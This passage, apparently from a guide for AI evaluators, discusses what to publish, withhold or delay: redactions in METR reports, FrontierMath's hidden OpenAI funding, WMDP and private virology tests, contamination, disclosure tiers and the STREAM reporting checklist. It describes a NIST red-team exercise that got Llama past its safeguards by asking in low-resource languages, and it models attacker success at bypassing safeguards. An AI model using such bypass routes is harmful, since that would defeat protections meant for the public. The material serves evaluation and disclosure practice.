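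*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler still had to ask METR for data to check whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. People who worry that investors or ministers will misread METR's graph therefore have a reason to want more of this data published.

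Evaluation reports are still redacted, but developers now ask for many of the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. By contrast, the next major assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed in November that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

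The public therefore received the conclusion without most of the evidence for it. AP (2026) reported that conclusion as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's reason for the redactions resembles the one ARC Evals gave in 2023, but Anthropic also profits when its rivals are slower. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction protects the world rather than the company. METR did at least keep the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

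### When a safety score measures capability

An evaluator might hope to avoid speeding up AI development by building safety benchmarks, so that companies compete to make models safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. Their term "safetywashing" means presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement.

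They gathered the scores of dozens of open models on ordinary benchmarks and combined them into one measure of general capability. If *z* is a model's score on benchmark *b*, adjusted so that all benchmarks share a common scale, the model's general capability is

$$\text{capability} = \sum_b w_b z_b$$

The method sets the weights *w* so that this single number captures as much of the difference between models as possible. The team then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. About half of the benchmarks followed it closely, so a developer could raise those scores just by building a more capable model.

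A safety benchmark that closely tracks general ability can encourage the acceleration its creators wanted to avoid, and it gives the developer a safety claim to advertise. The study doesn't show that this has happened, because it measured correlations between scores, not how companies responded. A capability evaluation is supposed to track general ability, but its publisher should not describe a rising score as progress on safety.

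*Measuring is not enough anymore* proposes that evaluators choose tests on which better model performance would be welcome. Its example is monitorability, or how easily people can oversee what a model is doing. If companies competed on that score, they would make AI that is easier to supervise. This is good advice for someone deciding what to measure next, but a hospital can't use such a test to find out whether a model can do the work.

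### FrontierMath and the developer that held the answers

A private benchmark can also help a developer. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and most readers had no reason to think that any AI company could see them.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned of the company's involvement only when it announced a record score for its o3 model in December. Epoch AI then updated its paper to acknowledge the partnership but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

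In early 2025, Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned all of them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

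Epoch AI was still finalising the separate set of 50 problems when it made this statement. *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the set therefore could not yet confirm OpenAI's record.

The contract explains only part of the delay. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and many of them did not know. Some might have refused to help if they had known that a developer would receive their work.

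A developer that holds both the problems and the answers can score every experimental version of a model and keep whichever changes raise the result, even if it has promised not to train on the problems. It would learn much less if it had to send each finished model to an outside tester. No public evidence shows how much FrontierMath sped up OpenAI's work, if at all, and the company has other hard problems to test its models on. But keeping the problems private did not reduce the risk of speeding up development, because the organisation best placed to use them already had a copy.

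Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It can also use the separate set of 50 problems to check whether a model does equally well when its developer has not seen the solutions. These changes let mathematicians refuse to take part and help readers judge a score more fairly, but OpenAI still has the solutions to the other 250 problems.

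## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

An evaluator who has decided to publish a finding must still decide what to include. The evaluator screens the test items first, because they carry the most risk, then chooses an audience for each part of the evaluation and a date for each release. It is safer to start with a small audience and widen it later.

### Screening the test items

A team can publish a test about weapons if its questions avoid the dangerous details. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Governments and developers had kept their own tests of hazardous knowledge private, so outside researchers had little to work with when trying to make models safer.

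A proxy question covers something close to the dangerous knowledge, such as a fact that an attacker would have to learn first. A model that answers proxy questions correctly can probably answer dangerous ones too, so its score is informative even though the questions are fairly harmless. For some of the most sensitive topics in biology, the team mainly used facts that an unskilled person could find through routine online searches.

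Specialists then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it at once. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked every question in those fields. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication complied with US export controls, which restrict the transfer of some technical information with military uses.

Removing a question after a single flag lets the most cautious reviewer decide, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. This suits benchmarks because they lose little when a harmless question is dropped. Adding reviewers also catches more sensitive questions. If each specialist notices 80% of them, one specialist would miss 20 out of 100, and three would miss about one, provided they don't tend to miss the same questions. Reviewers should also read the whole set together, because 20 questions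 about consecutive steps of one procedure can amount to a guide even if each is harmless alone.

The team removed 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive and used them as a private test. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions work as proxies for the sensitive ones. But both models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence that the proxies work for today's much stronger systems.

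Publishing the benchmark had a clear benefit. Li, Pan and colleagues used it to develop a method for making models forget hazardous knowledge. The method cut Yi-34B's score on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%, where guessing would earn 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. Other researchers can now compare their own methods on the same questions. The method does not stop someone from teaching an open-weight model the same facts again.

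Proxy questions are harmless to publish, but they measure dangerous capabilities less directly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* observes that many of the WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than real tasks. A model could answer them correctly and still be of little use to someone trying to work out why an experiment failed.

Developers still used the benchmark in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, gives Beam a score of 62.4% on the 408 chemistry questions. The models compared scored from 58.6% to 78.2%. A new company could therefore compare its model with its rivals' without asking anyone for access. Reflection also warned that a high score does not show that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

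Marking schemes need the same screening as questions. Reflection also ran a small trial in which novices used a model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Specialists marked the plans against 14 indicators and deliberately left several other key indicators out of the scheme so that it could not serve as a guide. The omission makes the scheme safer to share, but a plan could earn full marks and still lack an essential step.

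### Tests that stay private

The questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are not for general release. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, describes the test as 322 questions, often with a picture, in which an experiment has gone wrong and the model must work out why or what to do next. They cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find through web searches. These features make the VCT a better test of practical skill than WMDP, and they are also good reasons to keep the answers offline. Even so, according to Reflection, SecureBio left out explicitly hazardous material.

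A test with restricted access can still be widely used. TakeOverBench quotes an Anthropic system card that describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio also licenses evaluations to several leading developers. SecureBio has run the test on models before their release, when the developer can still change them.

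The scores are public. SecureBio's dashboard shows all its results, covering nine companies and more than three years. Reflection reported that Beam scored 52% on the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version of the test, compared with 21.1% for human experts. A minister can learn from these scores, without seeing any of the questions, that models now outperform specialists on them.

The public can't check whether a private test's questions are good, so the choice between a public and a private test depends partly on its purpose. Proxy questions are enough for comparing ways to remove hazardous knowledge, because researchers mainly need a common measure. A test of whether a model could help with laboratory work needs realistic problems, and if those problems contain new expert knowledge, they should stay private.

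### Secrecy and contamination

Secrecy also protects the score. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and would get a share *a* of the others right by its own ability. Its score is

$$c + (1 - c)a$$

If a model would normally get half of the questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The extra ten points make it look more capable than it is. WMDP has been online since 2024, so its questions may be in newer models' training data.

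MLCommons, an independent organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil society, keeps half the prompts in its chatbot safety test hidden. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. The two sets are equally difficult, so a model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it. Developers receive a grade for the official test but no record of individual prompts.

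A small test can't detect memorisation this way unless it is severe. If a model's true success rate is *p* and each set has *n* questions, the typical chance difference between its two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A gap needs to be about twice this size to be good evidence of memorisation. With 12,000 questions in each set and a success rate of 62%, a gap of just over one percentage point is enough. If the university group divides its 180 everyday items into two sets of 90, it needs a gap of about 14 points. The group would usually miss the ten-point inflation in the example above, but would catch a model that had learned most of the public answers.

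Contamination is a reason to keep test data secret even when the subject is harmless. NIST's *AITE FAQ* describes a programme that tests models on hidden data in fields such as genomics and video analysis. Evaluators should record why they withhold each item, because contamination stops mattering once the test is retired, while a corrected step for growing a virus may stay dangerous for decades.

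Private questions can also leak during testing, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question. Partly for this reason, Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which let them control who kept the data. The university group could run the open-weight model on its own computers, but it should get a written promise from each of the other developers not to keep the questions or train on them. FrontierMath shows why this matters, because OpenAI had most of the solutions even though the problems were private.

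### Three tiers of audience

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on who should see what. It sorts the contents of biological evaluations into three tiers. In this table, an asterisk marks an entry that may move to another tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific field; broad methods; methods and results of public benchmarks; participants; limitations; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\* |
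| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods; full descriptions of threats\*; detailed interpretation\*; elicitation techniques\* |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Weaknesses of specific models\*; training data; private datasets |

The tiers are precautionary, in that the Forum would widen an audience only when it is highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. It still wants the public to receive a good deal of information, including human scores for comparison and at least one sample question from a benchmark, with any dangerous detail, such as the name of a virus, redacted.

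The results can change the tier because a finding may be more sensitive than the evaluator expected. "The model answered 20% of the questions correctly" would usually be routine, but it belongs in a narrower tier if it confirms a new kind of threat. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum suggests that researchers may want to publish only a general level of risk and keep most of the details private.

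Some of the Forum's experts also argued for more openness when an evaluator claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This makes sense because such a claim reveals little that an attacker could use, and readers can't judge it without knowing the method. The drawback is that readers can infer from a sudden loss of detail that the evaluator found a dangerous ability.

The other disagreement was over publishing the elicitation techniques. As a compromise, the Forum suggests telling the public how many hours the testers spent and what general approach they took, such as giving the model tools. Readers can then tell if the testers made little effort, although they can't repeat the test.

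The guidance is hard to apply to open-weight models. The Forum would withhold a model's name if the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk, but it would name any model that is already public so that outside experts can help fix the problem. Both rules apply to a downloadable model with such a weakness. The second rule is less convincing here, because outside experts can't repair the copies people already have. The evaluator should withhold the name until the developer and biosecurity specialists have advised on whether naming the model would help anyone defend against it.

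The tiers reflect preliminary thinking among the Forum's members, which are AI developers, and some of the reasons they give for secrecy are commercial. An independent evaluator can use the same structure without adopting those reasons. Most evaluations outside biology need far less protection. For example, nearly everything in a test of spreadsheet skills belongs in the first tier.

### A ladder with reasons and dates

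The Forum chooses the audience according to the kind of information, whereas *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats openness as the default and offers four levels of release, with a documented reason for each restriction.

| Level | What the researcher releases |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, evaluation software, combined results and a summary of the uncertainties |
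| L1: public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, model parameters or attack details, and with the reason on record |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions |
| L3: delayed release | A notice of what exists and why it is restricted, followed by the material once the risk has fallen |

Navaie compares this with drug research, in which companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. An evaluator can likewise publish evidence for a claim without publishing the means to do harm.

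Unlike the other levels, the fourth concerns when to release something rather than who may see it. Evaluators will often combine it with controlled access so that specialists can examine the material during the delay. The ladder has no level for permanent secrecy. This is useful for most findings because it commits evaluators to releasing them eventually, but the answers to the 20 virus questions may never become safe to release. When the release date for such material arrives, the evaluator should reconsider whether to release it rather than do so automatically.

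Navaie also proposes that each restriction should be decided by a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside specialist. The committee has to describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the likely harm, consider redaction or controlled access, choose a level, and name a date or condition for reviewing the decision. If any of these is missing, it should not approve the restriction. When it approves a restriction, it signs a public entry that lists the categories of withheld material and the review date. Anyone can challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case hears the challenge.

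This procedure makes it harder to withhold an embarrassing result by vaguely citing safety. It takes more work than a small team might like, but three people can complete the form for a single set of questions in an afternoon. Navaie designed it for AI safety research and has not shown that it leads to better decisions. The test of the wider scheme examined whether reviewers could score eight papers consistently.

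The two proposals work well together because the Forum's tiers give a starting point for each part of an evaluation, and Navaie's form adds the reason and the review date that the tiers lack. They also place the burden of proof differently, one following the precautionary rule and the other the presumption of openness, so an evaluator who gets the same answer from both can be fairly confident in it.

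### What MLCommons published

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark (October 2026) shows how one team made these decisions for a finished study of eight open-weight models. Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm it could do rather than the harm they thought typical.

The team had two reasons for withholding each model's results for each kind of hazard. The first is the risk of misuse. For weapons of mass destruction, the team expects never to publish anything more detailed than a combined result for all the models. The second reason, accuracy, will not last as long. One of MLCommons' member organisations argued that anyone publishing such sensitive results has a duty to get them right, and the team agreed to publish them only with margins of error.

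It could not yet calculate proper margins of error. Its automatic judge misclassified 16.4% of the hazardous answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as hazardous. The samples were small, with 24 basic prompts for each hazard. If a model gives unsafe answers to three of 24 prompts, the measured rate is 12.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 31%, even with a perfect judge. A table based on such numbers could list a safe model as dangerous or lead a buyer to choose an unsafe one.

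The team had looked at child sexual exploitation as closely as at weapons, because the content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to these crimes, so the team now expects to publish them once it can give margins of error. An evaluator who had not consulted the people who would use the results might easily have assumed that the most repugnant category called for the most secrecy.

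In its report on Beam, Reflection published figures close to those MLCommons withheld, showing how often each of 13 named models refused high-risk biological requests. Three refused more than 60% of them, and the rest refused fewer than 36%. The accuracy objection is weaker here because Reflection used a larger sample, with 398 requests and three attempts at each. The misuse objection remains, although an attacker who can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model gains little from knowing which model refuses least.

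Maple and colleagues also gave developers 14 days' notice and, before publication, showed outside experts their preliminary results and disclosure plans. A developer could keep its model's name out of the results only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons describes its general policy as a balance between fair notice and timely testing. Two weeks is long enough for a developer to point out that the testers used the wrong settings, but too short for it to delay the results until the model is obsolete.

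### How long to wait

Evaluators should publish harmless findings as soon as they are ready. A hospital cannot use a result published in October when choosing a product in April, and by October the developer may have replaced the model. If the model is not yet on sale, evaluators should tell the developer first, because it can still change the product. They can then publish the result on the day the model is released.

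A repairable weakness justifies a longer delay before publication. The Frontier Model Forum advises against publishing an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. It would allow wider sharing after the repair or after a preset time, and gives 12 months as an example. Without a time limit, a developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never fixing the problem.

Waiting also becomes less useful over time, because attackers may find the weakness themselves. Suppose the chance of this is 5% a month. If the repair takes three months, there is a 14% chance that an attacker finds the weakness before it is fixed. Over 12 months the chance is 46%, and over two years it is 71%, by which time secrecy mostly prevents users from learning about the weakness.

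An evaluator can turn the Forum's advice into a simple rule:

$$\text{publication date} = \min(\text{repair} + \text{time to install},\ \text{report} + \text{limit})$$

Suppose the evaluator reports a weakness to the developer on 1 March 2027 and will wait at most 12 months before publishing. If the developer fixes it on 10 May and customers need 30 days to install the fix, the evaluator can publish on 9 June. If the developer does nothing, the evaluator can publish on 1 March 2028. Even then, it can keep the exact method private and publish only a warning that the model has an unrepaired weakness, so that customers can protect themselves.

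This rule only works if a repair is possible. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one. And once an answer that teaches someone to grow a virus has been published, no developer can undo that. For findings like these, the evaluator should set a date to review the decision. At the review, the evaluator should check whether the same information has become public elsewhere, which lowers the added risk, and whether new models or cheaper equipment have made it more useful to an attacker.

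### Telling defenders first

A cybersecurity evaluation can uncover thousands of software flaws that need repair. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding them. The company published an account of the model's abilities, and Project Glasswing, its programme for using them defensively, reported individual flaws to the people who maintain the software. Because the capability finding was separated from the dangerous details, everyone could learn that such a model existed and prepare for others like it, while maintainers had a chance to repair their programs before attackers learned where to look.

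Maintainers may not be able to fix flaws as quickly as a model finds them. If a programme reported 5,000 flaws and maintainers fixed 200 in the first six months, publishing the full list at that point would expose the 4,800 still unfixed.

Telling defenders first is better than telling everyone at once, but a warning protects people only if somebody has time to act on it. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can fix five flaws a month and receive 100 reports. They need 20 months to fix them all, so a 12-month disclosure deadline would expose 40 unrepaired flaws. An evaluator with that many findings should report the most serious ones first, include proposed fixes where possible, and set deadlines according to how fast the maintainers can work. The evaluator can publish the capability result before every flaw is fixed.

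### The laboratory-protocol test, part by part

The university group can now decide what to do with its test. Suppose it finishes the analysis on 1 March 2027. Two outside biosecurity specialists read all 200 items, and either can restrict an item. They clear the 180 everyday items and restrict the 20 about growing viruses. The group sends each developer the results for its own model on 1 March and plans to publish on 15 March, which gives the developers 14 days to report mistakes.

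The group will publish each model's score on the full test, including the 62% and the 51%, alongside the biologists' median of 44%. It will name all four models, because they are already on the market and a hospital can't use the scores without the names. It will not publish each model's score on the virus items. There are only 20 of these questions, so a model that gets 10 right could have a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the scores would help an attacker choose the best model for the purpose. Combining the four models' answers gives a more precise figure, which a regulator can use to judge how serious the problem is.

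Readers could calculate the withheld virus scores if the group published both the full-test and everyday scores. The best model scored 62% on the full test, or 124 of the 200 items. If the group also reported that this model got 114 of the 180 everyday items right, readers could subtract to find that it got 10 of the 20 virus items right. The group should therefore publish the score for the full test and leave out each model's everyday score.

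The everyday items are safe to publish, but releasing them all would spoil the test for future models. The group publishes a random 90 with their answers, so that readers can judge the items' quality, and keeps the other 90 private to check for contamination. It publishes transcripts only for the published items, because a transcript contains the question. The elicitation method was web search and repeated attempts, which any user might try, so the group can describe it in full. If it had trained a model specifically to do better on the virus items, it would publish only the general approach and the hours spent.

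| Part | Audience | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the full test and names of the models | Everyone | 15 March 2027 |
| Score on the virus items, all models combined | Everyone | 15 March 2027 |
| Score on the virus items, by model | Each developer, for its own model; vetted specialists | 1 March 2027 |
| 90 everyday items, with answers and transcripts | Everyone | 15 March 2027 |
| Other 90 everyday items, with answers and transcripts | The group only | Public when the group retires the test, by 15 March 2029 at the latest |
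| 20 virus items, with answers and transcripts | Vetted specialists, under supervision | From 1 March 2027; review on 15 March 2028 |
| Elicitation method | Everyone | 15 March 2027 |
| Interpretation: what the scores do and do not support | Everyone | 15 March 2027 |
| Interpretation: which steps in growing a virus the models helped with most | Vetted specialists and the government's AI testing institute | 1 March 2027 |
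| Any weakness in a model's safeguards | That model's developer | 1 March 2027; public in general terms after a repair, or on 1 March 2028 |

The paper should list the withheld parts, with the reasons and the review dates. If both specialists agree, it can also include one sample virus question, without the answer or the name of the virus. Researchers who want to test a new model on the virus questions can give the group access to the model and receive a score, so the questions never leave the university. If the group finds at the March 2028 review that a textbook now contains some of the answers, it can release those questions. It should keep the others private and set a new review date.

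## What is lost when findings are withheld, and who checks

Readers of the university group's paper can't inspect the 20 virus items, so they have to trust that the answers are right and that the group had a good reason to keep the items private. A developer's report on its own model requires more trust, because the developer earns more if the model looks safe.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives examples of companies in other industries that abused their control over evidence. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, which exposed many patients to serious heart risks. These cases are a good reason not to rely on a seller's word alone, though they don't show that AI developers behave the same way.

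Secrecy can also lead to too much caution. A minister who never sees a reassuring result may restrict a model that would have done no harm.

### A checklist for model reports

Eight researchers published STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers the part of a model report on chemical and biological benchmarks.

| Part of the report | Examples of what the developer should state |
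|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | What danger the test relates to; which scores would confirm or rule out a concern; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions; who wrote the marking scheme and how they checked it; how far markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on; how the testers drew out its full ability |
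| Performance | Typical and best scores; margins of error; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion; what would prove it wrong; how long staff had to study the results before release; any disagreements |

The full list has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives. Human and automatic markers have separate criteria, for example, so no test has to meet more than 23. The checklist applies to the report, not the test, so a developer can get full marks for a clear account of a poor test.

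Very little of this information is dangerous. Knowing how many questions a test had, or its margin of error, does not enable anyone to grow a virus. The most likely exceptions are the description of the threat, the sample question and the elicitation method.

### What three reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had helped to write the checklist themselves. To limit bias, two of them judged most of the tests separately, and they asked each company to point out mistakes. The companies could not have followed STREAM, which did not exist yet. But these were among the most detailed reports of the time, and some other developers had published no report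 for their leading models.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No single report came close to meeting as many as the reports did together. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's no more than 5 of 19.

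Much of what was missing would have been easy to add. Google gave margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. A reader of the original report would have learned only that it beat earlier Gemini models. (The comparison is too kind to the model on the virology test, where the experts had answered in a harder format.)

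None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a description of what evidence would overturn its conclusions. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether it tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one question with the dangerous words removed would have shown which, and would have done little to spoil the test.

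The virology test also shows how a harmless detail of method can hide a real change. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at solving problems in a virus laboratory. The models only had to choose one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

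Guessing is less likely to succeed in the harder format. If a question lists five statements, someone who guesses has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the only correct one, but a 1 in 32 chance of marking all five correctly as true or false. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so that a better model can't score higher. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, but readers had no warning that the format might hide an improvement.

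Some reports from 2026 are better on these points. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives the experts' score and the state of the model's biological filters, and Reflection's report on Beam gives the number of virology questions as well as the experts' score. Two examples don't show that the average report has improved.

### Drawing conclusions from silence

Missing details can themselves be informative. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. They also know that its developer publishes full details of 90% of safe results but only 10% of dangerous ones. If the developer publishes no details this time, the chance that the model is dangerous is

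$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 69\%$$

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. The developer stays silent about 18 of the dangerous ones and 8 of the safe ones, so 18 of the 26 models it says nothing about are dangerous. It publishes details of the other 74, only two of which are dangerous. Someone who reads only those reports will conclude that fewer than 3% of models are dangerous, when the true figure is 20%.

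If a developer withholds details only when the findings are bad, the omission gives careful attackers a hint about which models to try. It also falsely reassures readers who don't notice that anything is missing.

Silence is less informative if the developer also withholds safe results. If it publishes details of only half of them, perhaps for commercial reasons, it is silent about 40 safe models and 18 dangerous ones, and the chance that a model it is silent about is dangerous falls from 69% to 31%. Attackers then learn less from silence, but so do regulators, who might have investigated at 69% but may not at 31%.

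The best remedy is to decide what to withhold before seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers don't do this, because a worrying result can move a finding to a smaller audience. The university group withholds each model's score on the virus items whether it is high or low, so a reader who sees no score has no reason to change an estimate of 20%. A fixed rule also keeps reassuring scores from the public, and it works only if readers know that the group made the rule first. The group can show this by publishing a dated copy of the rule before it runs the test.

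Readers can't make any of these inferences if they don't know that something is missing. The four companies that participated in METR's Frontier Risk Report approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. The report acknowledges that it omits some supporting context without marking each omission. METR's assurance that the omissions did not matter to its conclusions is useful, but readers can't tell where to ask about missing context.

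### Who would use the missing detail

People withhold findings for commercial and political reasons as well as for safety. One example comes from the US government. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. The exercise was part of a NIST programme, run with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. For example, they could get Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu.

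The finished report was never published, as one of the participants confirms in a short blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). *WIRED* broke the story in August 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, *WIRED*'s sources said that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. One participant blamed opposition to work on diversity, and another theory is that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

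It is therefore certain that the report stayed private, but the reason is much less clear. The political explanation rests largely on unnamed sources, and the participant only hints at it in the post by noting that it was January 2025.

NIST could have had a good safety reason for withholding the 139 methods, at least until the companies had fixed them. But the researchers had also found that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to be useful. Publishing that finding would not have helped attackers, and every organisation that relied on the framework needed to know it. Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and could act on what they saw. Developers who weren't there had to wait until a magazine reported the findings. In July 2025 the administration's own AI action plan called for more testing of the same kind.

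Companies often give commercial and safety reasons for withholding findings at the same time, which makes the two hard to separate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two legitimate reasons why the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

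An evaluator can sort the reasons for withholding a finding by asking who would use the missing detail, and how. If an attacker would use it to avoid a failed experiment, the reason is safety. If a rival would use it to copy a training method, the reason is commercial. If a journalist or an opposition politician would use it, nobody should call the reason safety. Sometimes two reasons apply, as when a company fears that a detail would help its rivals build powerful models sooner, and then the report should give both.

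The distinction also affects how long secrecy should last. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers share some commercially sensitive facts, such as which family a new model belongs to, with auditors and regulators first and with the public after a short delay. A trade secret like that loses most of its value once the product is on sale, but instructions for growing a virus are just as dangerous after the launch as before it.

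### Scores with and without safeguards

A developer that tests a model only after adding safeguards can withhold the most important fact about a dangerous ability without leaving a visible gap. STREAM warns that such results can make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

Suppose two models both score 5% on a test of virus work with their safeguards on. Without them, model A scores 60% and model B scores 8%. If an attacker gets past the safeguards on a share *j* of attempts, the attacker can expect a score of

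$$j \times u + (1 - j) \times s$$

where *u* is the score without safeguards and *s* is the score with them. If half of the attempts succeed, the attacker gets 32.5% from model A and 6.5% from model B. The published 5% would have made the two look equally safe. For an open-weight model, *j* is close to 1 for anyone with the skill to strip the safeguards out, so the score without them is the one that matters.

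The score with safeguards is still useful because it describes what an ordinary customer would get. The gap between it and the score without safeguards also shows how much of the model's safety depends on filters that somebody has to maintain. A developer that publishes only the score without safeguards makes its product look more dangerous to the public than it is.

Publishing the score a model gets with its safeguards removed creates a real attention hazard, because attackers can learn how much they would gain by breaking the safeguards. The hazard is modest, since a single percentage contains no instructions. SecureBio published such a score for GPT-6.2 Astra. When even the percentage seems too sensitive, the developer can say whether the score crossed a threshold it had set in advance, and show the figure to someone independent.

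The university group has a small version of this problem, because it tested the models as customers receive them. Suppose the four models gave 80 responses to the virus items, of which 25 were right, 25 were wrong and 30 were refusals. The combined score is 31% if the group counts refusals as wrong and 50% if it leaves them out. It should publish both figures and the number of refusals. The 50% may still differ from the score the models would get without safeguards, because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest.

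### How attestation works

STREAM handles sensitive details through attestation, in which the developer shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. In their comparison, Reed and colleagues gave credit for a missing detail if the developer had said it was sensitive and supplied an attestation.

METR has done this kind of checking for Anthropic several times. In its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) found that the redactions were "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic gave in public and that the public version marked them accurately. For a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria, including how much they covered and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. The second of these helps to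 distinguish redactions made for safety from those made for commercial reasons, since a checker who has read the missing passage can say whether the stated reason for removing it is honest.

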